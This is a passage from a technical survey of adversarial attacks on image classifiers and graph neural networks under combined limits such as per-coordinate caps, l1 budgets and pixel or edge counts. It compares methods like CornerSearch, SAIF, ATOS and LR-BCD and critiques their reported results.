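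One experiment is closer to a joint constraint, because it kept the cap and put the price on a different norm. The base attack was the iterated fast gradient sign method with momentum:

| Price on | Success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 0.289 | 13.1 |
| l-infinity norm | 44.2% | 29.5 dB | 0.198 | 10.4 |
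| l2 norm | 44.6% | 28.4 dB | 0.258 | 9.5 |
| l1 norm | 42.4% | 28.7 dB | 0.241 | 7.7 |

The first two signal-to-noise ratios correspond to typical changes of about 11.5/255 and 8.6/255 per coordinate, so the l-infinity penalty reduced the total change by about a quarter. It did not reduce the largest change, which usually still reached the cap, but Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer coordinates reached it.

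The solution of the penalised problem does not easily explain this improvement. For a linear loss with gradient $g$, and ignoring the box, the best perturbation with largest change $t$ raises the penalised objective by $t(\|g\|_1 - \lambda)$. The attacker should therefore either move every useful coordinate to the cap or change nothing. The improvement probably comes from the curvature of the loss or the path the attack takes in its ten steps.

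When Dai and colleagues varied the cap from 2/255 to 32/255, the penalised attack still had better image quality at equal success rates, which suggests that the penalty doesn't simply act like a lower cap. For example, the ordinary attack needed a cap of 22/255 to succeed about half the time, and ST needed 20/255. However, they chose the strength of the penalty for each attack on the same 1,000 photographs, which makes its gains look somewhat larger. They also measured image quality automatically and didn't ask people to judge the images.

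The splitting isn't strictly necessary for the l-infinity penalty. Dai and colleagues introduced it because they saw no closed form for a step that handles the penalty and the cap together. But such a step only has to clip the perturbation to some level $t \le c$, and a one-dimensional search finds the best $t$. The splitting is more useful as a template for other norms. A price on the l1 norm only requires clipping each entry of $v$ to $[-\lambda,\lambda]$. For a hard l1 budget $B$, one would compute $w = v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)$ and set

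$$v_{t+1} = w - \beta\,\Pi_B(w/\beta).$$

Each additional norm would have its own $v$. The published tests used one $v$ at a time and no second hard budget. With such a budget, the perturbation could exceed $B$ before convergence.

### PyGRANSO and constraint folding

A general-purpose solver can handle all the norm limits without hand-derived projections. Liang and colleagues used PyGRANSO, which accepts nonsmooth objectives and constraints as long as they are differentiable almost everywhere. At each iteration it builds a quadratic model, solves it for a direction that balances the loss against the constraint violations, and searches along that direction for a step length. It stops when the constraint violation and a stationarity estimate are both below chosen tolerances.

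The quadratic models become slow to solve with thousands of constraints, and the box alone contributes 6,144 on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues therefore fold them into one. They replace each condition $c_i(\delta) \le 0$ with its violation, $\max(c_i(\delta), 0)$, and require

$$\big\|\big(\max(c_1,0), \dots, \max(c_n,0)\big)\big\|_2 \le 0.$$

For the perturbation $(1.3, -1.4, 0.2)$ and a cap of 1, the violations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the folded constraint has the value 0.5. It is zero exactly when every condition holds. The solver then needs one multiplier instead of thousands, but that multiplier doesn't show which coordinates limit the attack.

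Folding also helps with l-infinity limits. The gradient of the l-infinity norm depends only on the largest entries, so the solver would otherwise correct just a few coordinates at a time. With folding, it corrects every coordinate that exceeds the limit. Another adjustment caps the objective once the loss is high enough to guarantee an error, so that the solver doesn't keep increasing the loss while violating the limits.

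On CIFAR-10, PyGRANSO performed about as well as APGD for single norms when both used the margin between the scores as the loss. Under l2 attacks of radius 0.5, accuracy was 81.0% with PyGRANSO and 81.1% with APGD. Under l-infinity attacks of radius 0.03, it was 68.2% with PyGRANSO and 67.7% with APGD. With cross-entropy, however, PyGRANSO left l-infinity accuracy at 88.7%, compared with 69.4% for APGD, probably because the steep loss overwhelmed the constraint. PyGRANSO was also about ten times slower than APGD on the maximum-loss problem.

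PyGRANSO did best where no projection was available. Liang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images under a limit on a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's internal features. PyGRANSO found a valid attack for every image. The best earlier method, which used a penalty, succeeded on 97.0%, and a method based on approximate projections succeeded on 38.5%.

All these experiments used one distance and the box constraint. Each additional norm would only require another constraint, which makes this the easiest method to extend. But the solver does not keep the perturbation within the limits at every step, and it accepts a small violation at the end, usually up to 0.01 on the folded constraint. With a cap of 8/255, that would allow a single coordinate to exceed the cap by nearly a third, so a joint attack should finish with an exact projection and then check that the model still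 makes an error.

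## Limits on how many coordinates change and by how much

Some attacks limit the number of pixels that change, rather than the l1 or l2 norm of the perturbation, and also cap the size of each change. At most $k$ pixels may change, and the change $\delta_{ij}$ to colour channel $j$ of pixel $i$ must lie in an interval $[\ell_{ij}, u_{ij}]$. This interval contains zero and enforces both the cap and the box constraint on pixel values.

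Like the count limit on its own, this set is not convex, so strong duality and the guarantee for Dykstra's algorithm don't apply here.

Suppose a perturbation may change at most $k$ individual coordinates, each by at most $c$. The convex hull of these perturbations is the K-sparse polytope from earlier, with an l1 budget of $kc$ and a cap of $c$ on each coordinate. A linear loss always has a maximum at a corner of this polytope, and every corner changes at most $k$ coordinates, so the count limit and the l1 budget allow the same increase in loss for a linear model. The increases can differ for a neural network, because the polytope also contains perturbations that change many coordinates slightly.

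### Projection with a count and a cap

Exact projection is easy even though the set isn't convex. The count matters only for choosing which pixels to change. After that choice, the best value for each chosen pixel is its proposed change clipped to the interval, and the other pixels return to zero. Croce and Hein therefore project a proposed perturbation $v$ as follows:

1. Clip every $v_{ij}$ to its interval, which gives $z_{ij}$.
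2. Compute how much keeping pixel $i$ would reduce the squared distance to $v$: $\phi_i = \sum_j \big[v_{ij}^2 - (v_{ij} - z_{ij})^2\big]$.
3. Keep the clipped changes of the $k$ pixels with the largest gains $\phi_i$, and set the rest to zero.

The squared distance from $v$ to the result is $\|v\|_2^2$ minus the sum of the gains of the pixels kept, so no other choice of $k$ pixels gives a closer point. When two choices tie, $v$ has more than one nearest point.

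Here are five greyscale pixels with a cap of 0.2 and $k = 2$:

| Pixel | Original value | Proposed change | After clipping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The projection keeps pixels 2 and 3 and returns $(0, 0.2, -0.2, 0, 0)$, at a squared distance of 0.4325. Choosing the two largest proposals before clipping picks pixels 1 and 4, which can barely change, and returns $(0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, at a squared distance of 0.525. The order makes no difference for greyscale images if every pixel has the same cap and the box doesn't interfere, because the gain then rises with the size of the proposal.

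### PGD with a count and a cap

Croce and Hein put this projection into PGD, with gradient steps of fixed l1 length.

The attack can revise its choice of pixels only if its steps are long. If a pixel has already reached a cap of 0.2 and its gradient is now zero, its gain is 0.04. An unchanged pixel can then replace it only if a single step would change the unchanged pixel by more than 0.2 before the cap is applied. Croce and Hein used steps with an l1 length of about 118 when training networks, which makes such swaps possible.

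Their caps that follow local image variation need a different clip in colour images, because one number $\lambda_i$ controls all three channels of a pixel. The change to channel $j$ is $\lambda_i \sigma_{ij} x_{ij}$, where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the square root of the smaller of the horizontal and vertical standard deviations, and $|\lambda_i|$ is at most a constant $\kappa$. The value closest to the proposal is

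$$\lambda_i = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_{ij} x_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 x_{ij}^2},$$

clipped to the range that $\kappa$ and the box allow. Ranking the pixels by gain then works as before.

### CornerSearch

CornerSearch, from the same 2019 paper, needs only the model's scores and no gradients:

1. Try extreme changes to each pixel on its own. Without a cap, these are the eight colours at the corners of the RGB cube. With a uniform cap $c$, they are the eight combinations of $\pm c$, and with variable caps they are $\lambda_i = \pm\kappa$.
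2. For each wrong class, rank the changes by how far they raise its score relative to the correct class. Make one more ranking for whichever wrong class is closest.
3. Draw $k$ changes at random from the top $N$ of a ranking, apply them together and check the prediction. The change in place $i$ has probability $(2N - 2i + 1)/N^2$.
4. Repeat many times, starting with $k=2$ and raising $k$ until the model makes an error or $k$ reaches a maximum.

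With $N = 100$, the first change in the ranking is 199 times as likely as the last. The first step alone takes 8,192 model evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image, but they are independent and can run in large batches.

When the box was the only limit on how much each pixel could change, CornerSearch fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 99.6% of images and changed a median of 2 pixels out of 1,024. SparseFool, an attack that uses l1 as a stand-in for the number of changed pixels, fooled it on every image with a median of 12. The pixel-count limits weren't equal, since CornerSearch stopped at 50 pixels and SparseFool had no maximum. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Croce and Hein gave the attacks the same limit, 100 of 50,176 pixels. CornerSearch then succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD on 39.3%. CornerSearch took about 16 minutes per image there, while PGD took 13 seconds.

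Adding the variable caps reversed the ranking. These are the accuracies of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, about 88% accurate on clean images, when both attacks had the same limits:

| Limits | PGD | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, no cap | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| 100 pixels, variable caps with $\kappa = 0.4$ | 27.6% | 52.4% |

CornerSearch and PGD both did worse when the size of each pixel's change was capped, even though they could then change ten times as many pixels. PGD overtook CornerSearch, probably because small changes have to work together and CornerSearch ranks each change by its effect alone. CornerSearch also usually changed far fewer than 100 pixels, while PGD always changed all 100. PGD's changes were easier to see, and Croce and Hein suggest this is because it sometimes brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour.

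They had no human ratings, but one of their examples shows why they preferred variable caps to a uniform one. Two attacks each changed 2.7% of the pixels in the same photograph, and the changes were clearly visible with a uniform cap but very hard to see with variable caps.

### The homotopy attack

Both of these methods need a value or a maximum for $k$. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, put a price on the count instead and keep the cap as a hard limit:

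$$\min_\delta\ f(x+\delta) + \lambda\|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c,\quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $f$ is low when the attack succeeds and $\|\delta\|_0$ counts channel entries rather than whole pixels. A gradient step of length $1/L$ gives a proposal $v$, and the best response to it again has a closed form. It clips each entry, computes the same gain as Croce and Hein's projection, and keeps the entry if the gain exceeds $2\lambda/L$. In the five-pixel example, a threshold of 0.05 keeps pixels 2 and 3, and lowering it to 0.04 adds pixel 1.

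The attack begins with $\lambda$ so high that almost nothing changes, then lowers it in stages until the model makes an error. This gradual passage from an easy problem to a hard one is the "homotopy". Each stage starts from the previous stage's perturbation and runs an accelerated gradient method that discards bad extrapolations.

A small drop in $\lambda$ can make thousands of entries nonzero at once, so Zhu and colleagues added two safeguards. The first limits how many new entries each stage may add. The second applies when the average change to the nonzero entries is well below the cap, which suggests that the attack is stuck in a local minimum. The attack then optimises only those entries for a while before adding more.

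For the main test, Zhu and colleagues aimed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs at nine wrong classes each, with a cap of 0.05. The networks were a small convolutional one and Inception-v3. Every attack succeeded every time, so the comparison is in the average number of entries changed:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (of 3,072) | ImageNet (of 268,203) | Limit on each change |
|---|---|---|---|
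| Homotopy | 165 | 2,706 | hard cap of 0.05 |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 10,837 | hard cap of 0.05 |
| SAPF | 518 | 54,743 | none; average maximum of 0.051 and 0.054 |
| StrAttack | 546 | 55,410 | none; average maximum of 0.054 and 0.056 |

Only the comparison with GreedyFool uses equal limits. GreedyFool picks entries with large gradients and then removes the unnecessary ones. For SAPF and StrAttack (see the previous section), Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings until the average largest change was close to 0.05, although StrAttack could have used a hard cap, as it did in its original experiments. GreedyFool was much faster than the homotopy attack, taking 0.43 seconds per CIFAR-10 attack compared with 23 seconds.

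The homotopy perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average l1 norm of 7.96 over 165 changed entries, or about 0.048 per entry, so nearly every changed entry was close to the cap, as one would expect from a linear model.

The safeguards seem to matter more than lowering $\lambda$ during the attack. Without them, the attack changed 16,343 entries per ImageNet photograph instead of 2,889. A plain binary search for one fixed $\lambda$ changed fewer, at 13,582.

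### SAIF

*SAIF* writes the perturbation as a product, $\delta_i = s_i p_i$. The mask $s$ decides where to change the image and $p$ decides by how much. The count becomes a limit on the sum of the mask:

$$0 \le s_i \le 1, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le k, \qquad |p_i| \le c.$$

The attack moves both variables with Frank-Wolfe steps. In an untargeted attack, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to $s$ and $p$.
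2. Build a target mask with a 1 at the $k$ entries where raising the mask increases the loss most, and 0 elsewhere. If fewer than $k$ entries would increase the loss, use only those.
3. Build a target for $p$ by setting each entry to $c$ or $-c$, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Move $s$ and $p$ the same fraction of the way to their targets, and shorten the step if the loss doesn't improve.

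The relaxed problem allows exactly the perturbations with l1 norm at most $kc$ and no coordinate larger than $c$ in magnitude. Every product $s_i p_i$ has magnitude at most $c$, and these magnitudes add up to at most $kc$. Conversely, any $\delta$ within those two limits is such a product, with $s_i = |\delta_i|/c$ and $p_i = c\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)$. This set is convex, so an attacker could run Frank-Wolfe on it directly, without splitting the perturbation. The paper uses the split instead because the mask shows which parts of the image matter.

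The relaxation does not guarantee that at most $k$ entries change. A mask with $2k$ entries of one half satisfies the relaxed limit but changes twice as many entries as intended. The published algorithm has no step that rounds the mask, although the paper reports success rates for perturbations with at most $k$ nonzero entries.

The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and gave all attacks the same nominal limits. These are untargeted success rates with a cap of 10/255 and at most 1,000 changed entries, or 0.37% of the image:

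| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAIF | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| GreedyFool | 40.5% | 74.7% |
| SparseFool | 38.9% | 69.5% |
| PGD with count and cap | 11.2% | 11.6% |

Counting entries puts PGD at a disadvantage, because it selects whole pixels and usually changes all three channels of each.

In targeted attacks with the same cap and 3,000 entries, SAIF succeeded on 90.3% of images against Inception-v3, the homotopy attack on 58.3% and GreedyFool on 3.0%. On ResNet50, the homotopy attack's reported success rate is zero at every setting, even with 2,000 entries and no effective cap, where GreedyFool reached 96.2%. The homotopy attack was therefore probably not working properly on that network.

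Some of SAIF's success rates are surprisingly high. On CIFAR-10, it reportedly fooled a VGG-16 network on 91.2% of images by changing one channel of one pixel. CornerSearch tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, yet on another CIFAR-10 network it needed at least two pixels for half of the images it fooled. The difference between the networks might explain the gap, but so would a SAIF mask that spreads its total of 1 over many entries.

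### Groups of pixels

The same gain rule works for groups such as square patches. It adds up the gains of all entries in a patch, then keeps or drops the whole patch. Zhu and colleagues prove this for patches that don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, their group version changed an average of 5.5 of 80 patches, and every attack succeeded. It changed 502 entries, about three times as many as the ungrouped version, because the rule doesn't penalize changing more entries in a patch that is already in use.

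Overlapping patches let the changed region take more shapes, but they break this rule because each pixel belongs to several patches. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\sum_G \Big(1 - e^{-\|\delta_G\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation in patch $G$. An unchanged patch costs nothing. A patch with an l2 norm of 0.1 costs 0.39 when $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.86 when $\sigma = 0.05$, and almost exactly 1 when $\sigma = 0.025$. Their attack, ATOS, starts with a large $\sigma$, for which the penalty is convex, and shrinks it in stages. At the end it rounds the image to valid pixel values, which turns the smallest changes into zeros. With each pixel as its own group, the same penalty approximates the number of changed pixels.

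ATOS also penalises the largest change instead of relying on a strict cap. It does clip the perturbation during the search, but at twice a rough estimate of the size it should have. The table gives the average number of changed pixels in untargeted attacks, with the average largest change in brackets:

| Network | PGD with count and cap | GSA-SCAD | ATOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| small CIFAR-10 network | 113 (0.032) | 76 (0.031) | 48 (0.032) |
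| ResNet152 | 1,497 (0.020) | 851 (0.020) | 739 (0.019) |
| ViT-s16, a vision transformer | 1,368 (0.020) | 594 (0.020) | 459 (0.021) |

Success rates were 100% or just below, except for PGD on CIFAR-10, at 95.3%. GSA-SCAD, an earlier attack, starts with a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparse. It minimises the number of entries changed, so comparing the attacks by the number of pixels changed favours ATOS.

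The limits are equal only on average. On CIFAR-10, the largest change in ATOS perturbations had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so many images received changes well above the mean. ATOS may change fewer pixels partly because of these larger changes. When the attack on ResNet152 targeted the least likely class, ATOS changed 1,896 pixels and GSA-SCAD changed 1,709, which contradicts Heshmati and colleagues' statement that ATOS always changed the fewest pixels in these tests.

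PGD did far better here than in SAIF's tests. Here it fooled ResNet152 on every image by changing about 4,500 entries, with a cap near 5/255 on each change. In SAIF's tests it fooled ResNet50 on only 14.8% of images with 3,000 entries and twice the cap. This gap is another reason to doubt SAIF's baselines.

For overlapping patches, the comparison with StrAttack is more convincing, because ATOS had the smaller average on both measures. On ResNet152, untargeted ATOS changed 1,342 pixels with an average largest change of 0.026, while StrAttack changed 9,324 pixels with an average largest change of 0.037. Both attacks always succeeded. Without any control on the size of the changes, an earlier group attack called GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS on the same network (558 compared with 666), but it spread them over more patches and failed on 1.6% of images.

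### Total and per-node limits in graphs

Graph neural networks can classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker can add or remove edges, the links between nodes. Each edge either changes or doesn't, so the size of a change is fixed and only the number of changes is limited. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) allows at most $B$ changes in total and at most $b_v$ at node $v$, and shows how to prove that a prediction can't change under any attack within these limits.

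If only the total number of changes is limited, the attacker can change many edges at any one node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a citation network, is 798 edges, while the average paper has fewer than six. The attacker could replace all the edges of many papers, which may change their correct labels. Their attack, LR-BCD, was the first to target many nodes at once under both a total limit and a per-node limit.

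LR-BCD relaxes each possible edge change to a number between 0 and 1. With only a total limit, the projection is the familiar one for a budget and a cap. Per-node limits make it harder because every edge counts towards two nodes. The relaxed set is still convex, so Dykstra's algorithm would work, but each cycle would need a projection for every node. Gosch and colleagues use a faster approximation instead:

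1. Pick a random block of possible edges and take a gradient step on their values.
2. Sort the values from largest to smallest.
3. Accept each value in turn while the total limit and the limits of both its nodes have room, and reduce it if only part of it fits.
4. Replace low-valued edges in the block with new random ones and repeat.

At the end, the attack turns the values into whole edge changes that satisfy all the limits.

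The greedy projection can be far from exact. Suppose four nodes A, B, C and D may each have one changed edge, with two changed edges allowed in total, and the proposed values are 1 for the edge BC and 0.9 for AB and CD. The greedy method accepts BC, which rules out AB and CD because B and C have reached their limits. The exact projection is 0.4 for BC and 0.6 for each of the others. The greedy method changes only one edge, although changing AB and CD instead would have used the whole budget.

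The difficulty disappears when every edge counts towards only one limit. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), the attacker inserts new nodes, each with its own limit of $B$ edges. The paper proves that the nearest valid choice sets the $B$ largest values in each node's row to 1 and the rest to 0. The proof assumes that the attacker uses all $B$ edges. Setting a value $a$ to 1 instead of 0 reduces the squared distance by $a^2 - (1-a)^2 = 2a - 1$, so if the attacker could use fewer edges, the nearest valid choice would set to 1 only those of the $B$ largest values that are above one half.

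Gosch and colleagues compared LR-BCD with PR-BCD, a similar attack that has only the total limit. Both could change up to 25% as many edges as the targeted nodes had. LR-BCD could also change no more than half as many edges at a node as it originally had, rounded down, so nodes with a single link were off limits. The table gives the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network:

| Dataset | Clean | Total limit only | Total and per-node limits |
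|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Squirrel | 42% | 6.9% | 15.8% |
| synthetic graph | 62.0% | 47.1% | 45.1% |

The per-node limits preserved 7 to 14 points of accuracy on the four real datasets. Part of this difference may come from the greedy projection missing better attacks. On the synthetic graph, the more restricted attack did slightly better, which can't be true of the best possible attacks. The standard errors on that graph are more than four points, so the result may be noise.

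Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid the relaxation. They argue that a gradient estimates the effect of changing one edge at a time, while two changes together can have the opposite effect. EvA is a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a list of edges to change, so limiting the length of the list enforces the total budget. The algorithm keeps the lists that lower accuracy most, splices pairs of them together and replaces some edges at random. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack and also did better under per-node limits.

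Recent attacks don't always include a per-node limit. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attack models that detect money laundering in networks of bank accounts. Their attacker redirects up to $\Delta$ transactions to other recipients. The attack gives each transaction a probability of being redirected, keeps the sum of these probabilities within $\Delta$ by the same budget-and-cap projection, and then samples actual changes. To be harder to notice, the attack also penalises changes in the number of short cycles, in which money returns to its sender after two or three transfers. Neither the budget nor this penalty limits the changes at any one account, so the attacker could redirect every payment an account sends.

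## Experiments that cap each coordinate while fixing the total change

Two studies from October 2026 directly test l1 attacks that also have a cap on each coordinate. Shirian and colleagues fix the l1 budget and tighten the cap to see how much attack success remains. Shirian and Vadaei fix both limits and look for a better way to use the budget. The studies share two authors, and no independent group appears to have repeated either one by early December 2026.

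### How tight the cap can get

Shirian and colleagues adapted three attacks: l1-APGD, SLIDE and the fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues. In the capped runs, they replaced each attack's projection with the exact joint one and left its loss and steps unchanged. Each attack ran for 100 steps at caps of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, and with no cap beyond the box. The main budgets were 20 on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories). A budget of 4 is a third of the usual 12, but is enough to fool normally trained networks on about nine images in ten.

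For each model and attack, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. Each cell gives that cap in units of 1/255, followed by the success rate without and with it:

| Model | l1-APGD | SLIDE | Fast minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16: 96.0% → 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16: 96.4% → 95.0% |
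| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2: 92.2% → 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8: 89.7% → 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16: 76.0% → 74.0% |

All 18 caps are 32/255 or tighter, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. The selection rule already guarantees 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%. At 2/255, an attacker must change at least 510 coordinates, about a sixth of a CIFAR image, to use the full budget of 4, yet l1-APGD still fooled the CIFAR-100 WideResNet on 98% of images. Requiring the attacks to keep 99% of their uncapped success raises the median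 cap to 32/255.

The linear theory suggests two reasons why a cap might weaken the attack so little. First, on a linear model, a cap lowers the attacker's gain from $B$ times the largest gradient entry to $B$ times the average of the $B/c$ largest (if $B/c$ is a whole number). This reduction is small if many entries are nearly as large as the largest. Second, a cap has little effect if the budget is larger than most images require, because a less efficient perturbation can then still succeed. The study doesn't separate the two explanations, but one of its results fits the second. Doubling the budget to the values in the table made the selected cap tighter in 10 of the 18 cases and left it unchanged in the other eight.

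SLIDE's capped and uncapped runs differ in projection as well as in the cap, because the uncapped runs used its original sequential projection and the capped runs used the exact one. Croce and Hein had found that exact projection makes SLIDE slightly stronger, so its uncapped success is probably a little too low here, and the share of that success it retains under a cap a little too high. The main finding doesn't depend on SLIDE, though. All three 32/255 caps in the table are for SLIDE, and the other two attacks never needed a cap looser than 16/255.

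### The same total, spread more widely

A capped attack could have smaller changes simply because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation, measured its l1 norm, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that budget. They compared the largest changes and the effective number of changed coordinates, $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ coordinates change by equal amounts. These are the medians for l1-APGD:

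| Model | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective coordinates, capped | Effective coordinates, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 78/255 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 117/255 | 1,770 | 215 |

The uncapped reruns succeeded on 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of the ImageNet images. So for most images on which the capped attack succeeded, a concentrated perturbation and a widely spread one with the same l1 norm both worked.

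The concentration of the uncapped perturbation depends partly on the algorithm that finds it. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared l1-APGD with a Frank-Wolfe attack that used the almost identical norm with $p = 1.01$. On most models, l1-APGD changed more pixels. The 80% fall in the largest change would therefore be different with another uncapped attack.

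The capped images were also closer to the originals by LPIPS and by DISTS, a similar automatic measure. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS of l1-APGD by 68% and its median DISTS by 62%. For SLIDE, a cap of 8/255 lowered them by 26% and 18%. The differences persisted when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which both versions of an attack had succeeded. They did not ask people whether the changes were harder to see.

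### Clipping a finished attack

One could also impose a cap by running the ordinary attack and then cutting every change down to the cap. The clipped perturbation satisfies both limits, but the attack has no chance to spend the freed budget elsewhere. Shirian and colleagues tried this on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Cap enforced at every step |
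|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| Fast minimum-norm | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Testing only clipping would have suggested that the network was fairly safe from capped attacks, when it was wrong on more than nine images in ten. Clipping probably weakens the minimum-norm attack more because that attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The perturbed image lies just across the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation restores the correct prediction. l1-APGD keeps raising the loss after the model has made an error, so some of its perturbations still cause an error after part of the change is removed.

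### Success that rises under a tighter cap

On the ImageNet vision transformer ViT-B/16, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap, 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Both capped rates are higher than the uncapped rate, which seems impossible because a cap only removes perturbations that the attack could otherwise use.

This happened because the uncapped attack missed perturbations that exist. It fooled the model on 508 of the 800 test images, while the capped attack fooled it on 630. So on at least 122 images, the uncapped search failed even though the capped search found a perturbation within the uncapped search's limits. The fast minimum-norm attack reached 76.00% without a cap, which also shows that the uncapped l1-APGD run was weak.

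A cap may help because l1-APGD bases the breadth of its later steps on its best perturbation. With a cap, that perturbation has to cover more coordinates to use the budget, so later steps stay broad. Without one, the search can narrow too early to a few coordinates. This would weaken the attack particularly on vision transformers, because Eilers and colleagues found that these models resist attacks with $p$ near 1 better than convolutional networks do, and that such attacks have to change a large share of the pixels. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

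More search should shrink the gap if the cause is an imperfect search. Shirian and colleagues checked this on a different model, ResNet-50, where the gap was smaller. They ran l1-APGD five times on 700 images, without a cap and with a cap of 64/255, and kept the perturbation with the highest loss for each image:

| Runs | No cap | Cap of 64/255 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% | 4.00 points |
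| 2 | 91.14% | 93.71% | 2.57 points |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% | 2.00 points |

The gap halved but didn't close. After five runs, only the capped attack had succeeded on 18 images, and only the uncapped attack on four. Both had succeeded on another 643, for a total of 665 out of 700, so a perfect uncapped attack would succeed on at least 95.0% of these images. The minimum-norm attack with 500 steps had a larger gap, succeeding on 90.29% without the cap and 95.00% with it. The much larger gap on the vision transformer was not tested with repeated runs in the same way.

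These errors affect the main results because the selection rule compares capped success with whatever the uncapped attack achieved. On the vision transformer, a cap of 4/255 kept 106% of the uncapped l1-APGD success but only 85% of the success at 32/255, so it would have failed the 95% test if measured against the best known result. A correction is possible without new attacks, by counting an image as broken at a given cap if the attack succeeded at that cap or any tighter one. The success rate then cannot rise as the cap tightens.

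Scionis and colleagues take a similar approach to single norms, pooling many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They point out that high accuracy under attack can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual evaluation can't distinguish the two. When allowed 12,000 queries (forward and backward passes), their l1 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences they tested. Shirian and colleagues checked their uncapped CIFAR-10 attacks against AutoAttack, which succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 images, compared with 96.2% for l1-APGD and 95.7% for the minimum-norm attack. They did not run AutoAttack with a cap.

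Although the searches were imperfect, each successful perturbation proves that the model can fail within the limits, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on a perfect attacker's rate. A perfect attacker's uncapped rate can't exceed 100%, so the measured capped rate is also a lower bound on the share of success that a perfect attacker would retain under the cap. For l1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this share is at least 92.65% at a cap of 16/255. On the vision transformer at 4/255, the lower bound is only 67.25%.

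On a subset of the images, five restarts of l1-APGD against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 raised the attack's success rate from 95.58% to 98.08% without a cap and from 91.81% to 93.94% with a per-coordinate cap of 16/255. The capped attack's success rate was still 95.8% of the uncapped attack's.

### Adversarially trained models

The lower bound is much less useful for models that resist most attacks, since a success rate of 10% guarantees only that a perfect attacker would retain 10%. Shirian and colleagues tested four such models with two of the attacks, at the same budgets of 4 and 20. These were the tightest caps that kept 95% of the measured success:

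| Model | Training attacks | l1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | l1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | union of l1, l2 and l-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | l-infinity | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | l-infinity | no cap | 4/255 |

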